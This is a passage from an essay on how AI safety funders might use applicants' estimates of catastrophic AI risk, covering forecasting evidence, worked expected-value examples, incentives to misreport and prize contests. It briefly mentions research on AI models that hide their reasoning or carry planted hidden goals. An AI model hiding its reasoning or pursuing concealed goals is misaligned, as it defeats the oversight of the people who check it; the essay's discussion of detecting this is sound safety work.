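The advantage is also smaller when evidence is weak. If w is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the pessimist's gain from a publicly visible result falls from 1.25 to 0.29, and nine-tenths of the disagreement remains. A test may be able to show fairly decisively whether today's models hide their reasoning, but probably not whether anyone could control a superintelligence, at least until somebody builds one. Disagreement is therefore most useful on narrow questions that an experiment can answer, and these are fairly different from the questions on which people with p(doom)s of 25% and 95% disagree.

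An applicant's beliefs may also not shape the project at all, because the applicant has to win the grant. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows more about several projects than the decision maker and recommends one. The two value the projects in the same way, but the adviser gives no weight to what the decision maker could do with the money elsewhere. When that alternative is moderately attractive, the adviser leans towards recommending projects that look better to the decision maker, even when both would be better off with a different one.

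A safety funder may prefer giving to a health charity over backing a long shot. A pessimistic applicant who privately thinks a long shot is best may therefore propose an incremental project instead. The funder then sees a proposal that a moderate could have written and never hears about the project that the pessimist had special reason to think of.

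## Should a funder choose applicants by their risk estimates?

An applicant's p(doom) doesn't itself affect the value of a grant, but a funder might still use it as a shortcut, because a moderate estimate could be a sign of something that does matter, such as a workable plan or good judgement. The shortcut is useful only to the extent that moderate estimates predict those qualities, and it may stop working once applicants know about it.

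### The case for preferring moderates

People who think a problem is solvable usually have some idea of how to solve it. They can describe the steps by which their project would make the world safer, and a funder can check each step. An applicant who puts p(doom) for this century at 99% may also have a plan, but expects it to fail, like nearly every other plan.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a related advantage in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025). His "moderates" look for cheap safety measures that AI companies could adopt, while his "radicals" campaign for costly restrictions, as MIRI does. Moderates have to persuade company staff who know the subject well and will notice a bluff. They also make specific requests and can see whether anyone acts on them. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less about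 AI, and Shlegeris thinks many of them become careless as a result.

If Shlegeris is right, a funder can expect better-informed progress reports from moderates. But his categories describe what people work on, and someone with a very high p(doom) can still work on cheap safety measures, as a reader pointed out in the comments. Shlegeris is a fair example himself, since he describes AI companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world". A funder who wants the advantages he lists should ask applicants who they have to convince and what they will ask those people for. Shlegeris also concedes that moderates can become too friendly towards AI companies, and that none of this shows they have the right strategy.

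The other argument for moderates concerns calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 99% likely happen about 99% of the time. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, because none has ever happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that even forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive can't yet be checked against outcomes. It also finds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the risk.

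Experts disagree so widely about the risk that near-certainty is hard to justify. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who says 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the risk at effectively zero. If equal numbers of well-informed people answer 99% and 1%, half of them will have given the true outcome a 1% chance, whatever happens. An outsider who can't tell which half that will be shouldn't be as confident as either.

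AI models give moderate estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a survey question about the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas people's answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. However, the models probably learned from much the same text, so their agreement is far weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent experts.

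### Why a very high estimate is a weak reason to reject someone

An applicant with a very high risk estimate may be right. A funder that rejects everyone whose estimate is above 90% will hear few arguments that could show its own estimate is too low.

The calibration argument also applies to people who confidently dismiss the risk. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including subject experts and "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. But according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups underestimated progress in AI, and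 the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the scores that AI systems later achieved.

| Test of AI systems | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while the concerned experts put it at 20%. Rapid progress is not the same as catastrophe, and scores on different tests tend to rise together, so the table shows little more than one surprise. Still, a funder who rejects a 99% estimate as overconfident should be even more suspicious of 0.12%, because it gives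 catastrophe only about an eighth of the chance that the 99% estimate gives to avoiding it.

Low estimates can also come from unfamiliarity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. That doesn't prove the more concerned experts right, because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to study it.

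Even if people with moderate risk estimates propose better projects on average, knowing an applicant's estimate helps little once the funder has read the proposal. Suppose 60% of moderates' projects are good, compared with 40% of those from pessimists, whose estimates are very high, and a reviewer judges any project correctly 80% of the time. After a favourable review, a moderate's project is 86% likely to be good and a pessimist's 73%. After an unfavourable review, the figures are 27% and 14%. A pessimist's project with a favourable review is therefore much more likely to be good than a moderate's with an unfavourable one, and risk estimates are useful mainly for choosing between projects with similar reviews. Nobody has measured the real percentages, so a funder who used estimates this way would be guessing which group proposes better projects.

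A funder also needs people who doubt its plans. Suppose it is about to spend $10 million on a plan that has a 30% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and a $200,000 review would find the flaw half the time. The review would save $1.5 million on average, before subtracting its cost, and pessimists are the most likely to propose it.

### Two applicants and one funder

Suppose a funder's p(doom) for this century is 30%. Applicant A's is 99%, and A's project would multiply the odds of survival by 1.10. Applicant B's is 30%, like the funder's, and B's project would multiply those odds by 1.05. Both projects cost the same.

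| | Multiplies the odds of survival by | Gain on the applicant's own estimate, percentage points | Gain on the funder's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A (99%) | 1.10 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Applicant B (30%) | 1.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A funder who judges each project by its applicant's own p(doom) will think B's project is ten times as good as A's. If the funder uses their own estimate for both, A's project is twice as good as B's. The ranking reverses because the first comparison uses a different baseline risk for each project. With the same baseline for both, A's project is always better. For example, if A is right about the 99%, A's project gains 0.1 points and B's gains 0.05.

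The weak point in this calculation is the 1.10, because A's opinion of the project may depend on A's view of the problem. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 20% chance that A is right about AI and the risk is 99%, and otherwise puts the risk at 13%, for an average of about 30%. If A's project multiplies the odds by 1.10 in both cases, it gains 0.85 points on average and B's gains 0.44. Both figures are lower than in the table because uncertainty about the problem's difficulty lowers the marginal effect. If A's project instead fixes a flaw that exists only if A is right, it gains 0.02 points on average, and B's gains 22 times as much.

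B's project may also depend on B's view, but that lowers its expected value much less. If it works only when A is wrong, it still gains 0.43 points, because almost all of its value came from that case. This may be the best argument for funding moderates. There is plenty to gain in a world where survival is fairly likely, whereas a project designed for a nearly hopeless world can meet its goals and barely change the outcome. This is still a reason to compare projects rather than risk estimates, because A could propose a project that works in both cases, and the funder can ask whether it does.

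### What applicants gain from a high or a moderate number

In an old exchange on LessWrong, one person argued that fear of doom creates organisations with a stake in that fear. The people with the highest estimates start these organisations, which try to grow as all organisations do, and donors give in proportion to how likely they think doom is. The organisations will therefore promote high estimates, which makes them a poor source for the true figure. The other person agreed that such organisations are biased, but thought a better objection was that their work might be irrelevant, because the danger could prove either impossible to stop or never real.

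A donor who takes that second objection seriously, and so prefers problems that can be solved, gives applicants a different incentive, which is to report estimates closer to 50%. In the logistic model, the marginal effect of work is largest when the odds are even. Someone who believes p(doom) is 95% but reports 50% makes their work look about five times as valuable as it would under their real estimate. Someone who believes it is 2% and reports 50% makes theirs look about 13 times as valuable.

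In a reply to Shlegeris, Yudkowsky wrote that the circle around Open Philanthropy already selects moderates for believing "nice-sounding moderate things" and treats anyone who reasons differently as an extremist. His examples were two reports from around 2021. One gave 2050 as the median date for human-level AI, and the other estimated the risk of catastrophe at 5%. The 2050 date does look late now, but two mistaken reports don't show that a wish to sound reasonable caused the mistakes. Other readers also corrected his description of the second report, and one objected that anybody can call an error obvious once the answer is known. Predictions should count in people's favour only if they recorded them beforehand.

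The dispute about motives came up again in a forum discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. One commenter claimed that safety workers have a "giant financial and status incentive" to exaggerate. Another replied that AI safety research isn't among the thousand best ways to get rich and famous. The first answered that safety workers' jobs and standing depend on the risk being high. A third objected that this kind of explanation is too easy to vary, since AI developers profit from playing the danger down and the same story could discredit experts on nuclear war or climate change.

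People with high and low estimates both have motives for holding them, whatever the truth is, so motives can't show which estimate is correct. Differences in who enters each profession can't show it either. Perhaps only people who put the chance of AI catastrophe above 1% become safety researchers, but then the forecasters who didn't switch to safety work are a filtered group too. A funder can't remove all these biases, but it does decide which answers on its application form to reward.

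A funder that discounts applicants' estimates still gives them a reason to exaggerate. One forum commenter, who put the risk from AI this century at about 5%, described partly deferring to worried experts but marking their figures down, and recognised that this probably gives those experts a reason to report ever more extreme numbers. If a funder halves every estimate, an expert who wants it to believe 40% has to say 80%, and an honest expert who says 40% persuades it of only 20%. Another reader accepted that the incentive could exist but saw no sign of people acting on it.

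Suppose applicants know that a funder prefers estimates between 10% and 50%. Of its 100 applicants, 60 hold estimates in that range and 40 don't. If half of those 40 change their answers to fit, 80 people report a moderate estimate, and a quarter of them don't hold one. The funder then turns away the 20 people outside the range who answered honestly and considers the 20 who didn't. If all 40 change their answers, every applicant reports a moderate estimate, and the funder learns nothing from the question.

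If a funder favored applicants with lower risk estimates, few applicants would have to lie to give one. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 90% this century might truthfully say 30% for the next five years, or 30% if governments cooperate. Nobody could catch a false answer either, because it describes a private belief and events won't test it before the grant ends. A funder that wants the estimates for research could ask for them after making its decisions, when applicants have less to gain from understating them.

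### Questions that tell a funder more

Sarma and colleagues explain that decision-makers often ignore forecasts because they learn little from hearing that an event has a 20% chance about whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how the outlook would differ under different investments or policies. A funder can likewise ask how the outlook would differ with and without a grant.

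| Question for the applicant | What a useful answer gives the funder | How an applicant could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What is your p(doom)? | A rough idea of their outlook | Report whatever the funder prefers |
| By how much would the project change the odds of survival? | An effect to combine with the funder's own baseline risk | Exaggerate the effect |
| Under what conditions does it work? | The kinds of world in which to count that effect | Leave out an awkward condition |
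| What would show that it is failing? | A point at which to stop paying | Choose a test that is too easy |

Optimists and pessimists can agree on the factor by which a piece of work would change the odds of survival. Christiano illustrated this by imagining the same research breakthrough from his own position and from Yudkowsky's. An applicant who gives only the factor can easily inflate it, so the funder should also ask how the applicant arrived at it. Suppose A's factor of 1.10 comes from a 20% chance that a new safety technique works, a 50% chance that companies then adopt it, and a doubling of the odds of survival if they do. A reviewer who knows how AI companies operate can challenge the 50% without having an opinion about p(doom).

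Using the chance of success and the size of the effect separately also gives a more accurate value than using their average. A 10% chance of doubling the odds of survival multiplies them by 1.10 on average, but at the funder's baseline risk of 30% it adds only 1.2 percentage points to the chance of survival. A project that was certain to multiply the odds by 1.10 would add 2.0 points, because each further increase in the odds adds less to the chance of survival. A's project is still slightly better than B's, but no longer twice as good.

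A funder could ask whether a project would help if AI proved fairly easy to control, if it proved extremely hard to control, and if very capable systems arrived within two years. An applicant with a very high risk estimate who can explain how the work helps in the easier case has answered the main worry about such applicants. An applicant with a moderate estimate should have to explain how the work helps in the harder case. For example, someone who proposes to improve a company's existing safety training should know whether the improvement would still work on a much more capable model.

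Evidence of failure is easiest to use if the funder and applicant agree on what will count as failure before the grant is paid. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete, observable triggers for rethinking a strategy. For example, planners who assume that human-level AI is far off should reconsider once AI systems can finish software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or once they do more than half of AI research. A grant to develop a method for finding hidden goals in AI models could require a test after six months on models in which another team has planted such goals. The project would stop if the method found fewer than half of the planted goals.

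Triggers also let a funder start more projects. Suppose each project costs $300,000 up to the test and $700,000 afterwards, and 60% of projects fail the test. Stopping those projects cuts the average cost from $1 million to $580,000, so the same budget can start about 70% more projects. An applicant who can't name a result that would count as failure is asking the funder to rely on the applicant's judgement alone, whatever the applicant's p(doom) is.

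If the funder wants to assess an applicant's judgement, short-term predictions are a fairer test than p(doom). The Forecasting Research Institute brought together sceptics and concerned experts, who worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. An applicant could likewise name a few developments they expect during the grant, give a probability for each, and say how each would change their plan. The funder can then consider how the predictions turned out when deciding whether to renew the grant. There will be too few to measure calibration, but they will reveal serious overconfidence, such as being 99% sure of several things that didn't happen.

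### Paying for arguments instead

A funder worried that its own p(doom) is wrong can offer money for arguments that would change it, whatever the people making them believe. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) describes one such offer. The Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its main assumptions about AI, including a 15% chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control if somebody develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace human labour, by 2070. It offered $500,000 for analysis that moved this estimate down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for analysis that moved it below 3% or above 75%.

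Two months later, FTX was bankrupt, the Future Fund's staff had resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid. Beckstead and colleagues had admitted that the prize design encouraged people to hold views different from the funder's, but thought this was hard to avoid, because information can't change a decision without changing a belief. They added $200,000 prizes for the best statement and the best critique of the existing position, and a panel of superforecasters to check whether the funder had judged fairly.

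One reader, Nuño Sempere, pointed out that a contestant with evidence in both directions would do best to submit only one side, since the other would pull the funder back from the threshold. He preferred paying for each shift in belief in proportion to its size. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that a shift a tenth as large is worth only about a hundredth as much. A one-point shift might move 1% of a budget and make that money 1% more useful, while a ten-point shift would move 10% and make it 10% more useful. Proportional payment gives better incentives for honesty, but thresholds more closely match what the funder gains.

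However, the larger prize was not always for the more useful discovery. In the logistic model, raising the risk estimate from 15% to 35% makes research on safer AGI 1.8 times as valuable, while raising it to 75% makes the research only 1.5 times as valuable, even though the prize for that change was three times as large. The value of a campaign to stop anyone building AGI rises in proportion to the danger of building it, so the campaign becomes 2.3 times as valuable at 35% and five times as valuable at 75%. How much the funder should pay for an argument therefore depends on which grants it is considering.

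Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 for six essays on when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe. It drew 135 submissions, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Most of the winning essays were sceptical of high risk or of early AGI. One argued that AI systems have less than a 1% chance of becoming deceptive by default, and another argued that financial markets don't expect AGI within thirty years. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its tournament, which it considered the best recent challenge to its views.

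Some readers took the essay contest's results as a sign that Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried. Schukraft answered that the essays hadn't changed the judges' views much. The judges had wanted the strongest challenges to their own position, so the winners were naturally more sceptical than the judges. The judges had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. A contest like this can therefore bring in opposing arguments without the funder having to favour pessimists or moderates when it gives grants. But the small effect on the judges suggests that such a contest won't quickly settle the funder's own p(doom).

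Neither contest included a direct question about how much a grant would change the risk. Michael Dickens pointed this out when the Future Fund announced its prize. He thought it would be very hard to persuade the funder that the risk was 1.5% instead of 15%, but much easier to persuade it that solving alignment would cost ten times as much as it assumed. Either change would make its grants about a tenth as cost-effective, but only an argument for the first could win the main prize. Beckstead replied that the Future Fund had chosen to start with questions it could explain and judge cleanly.
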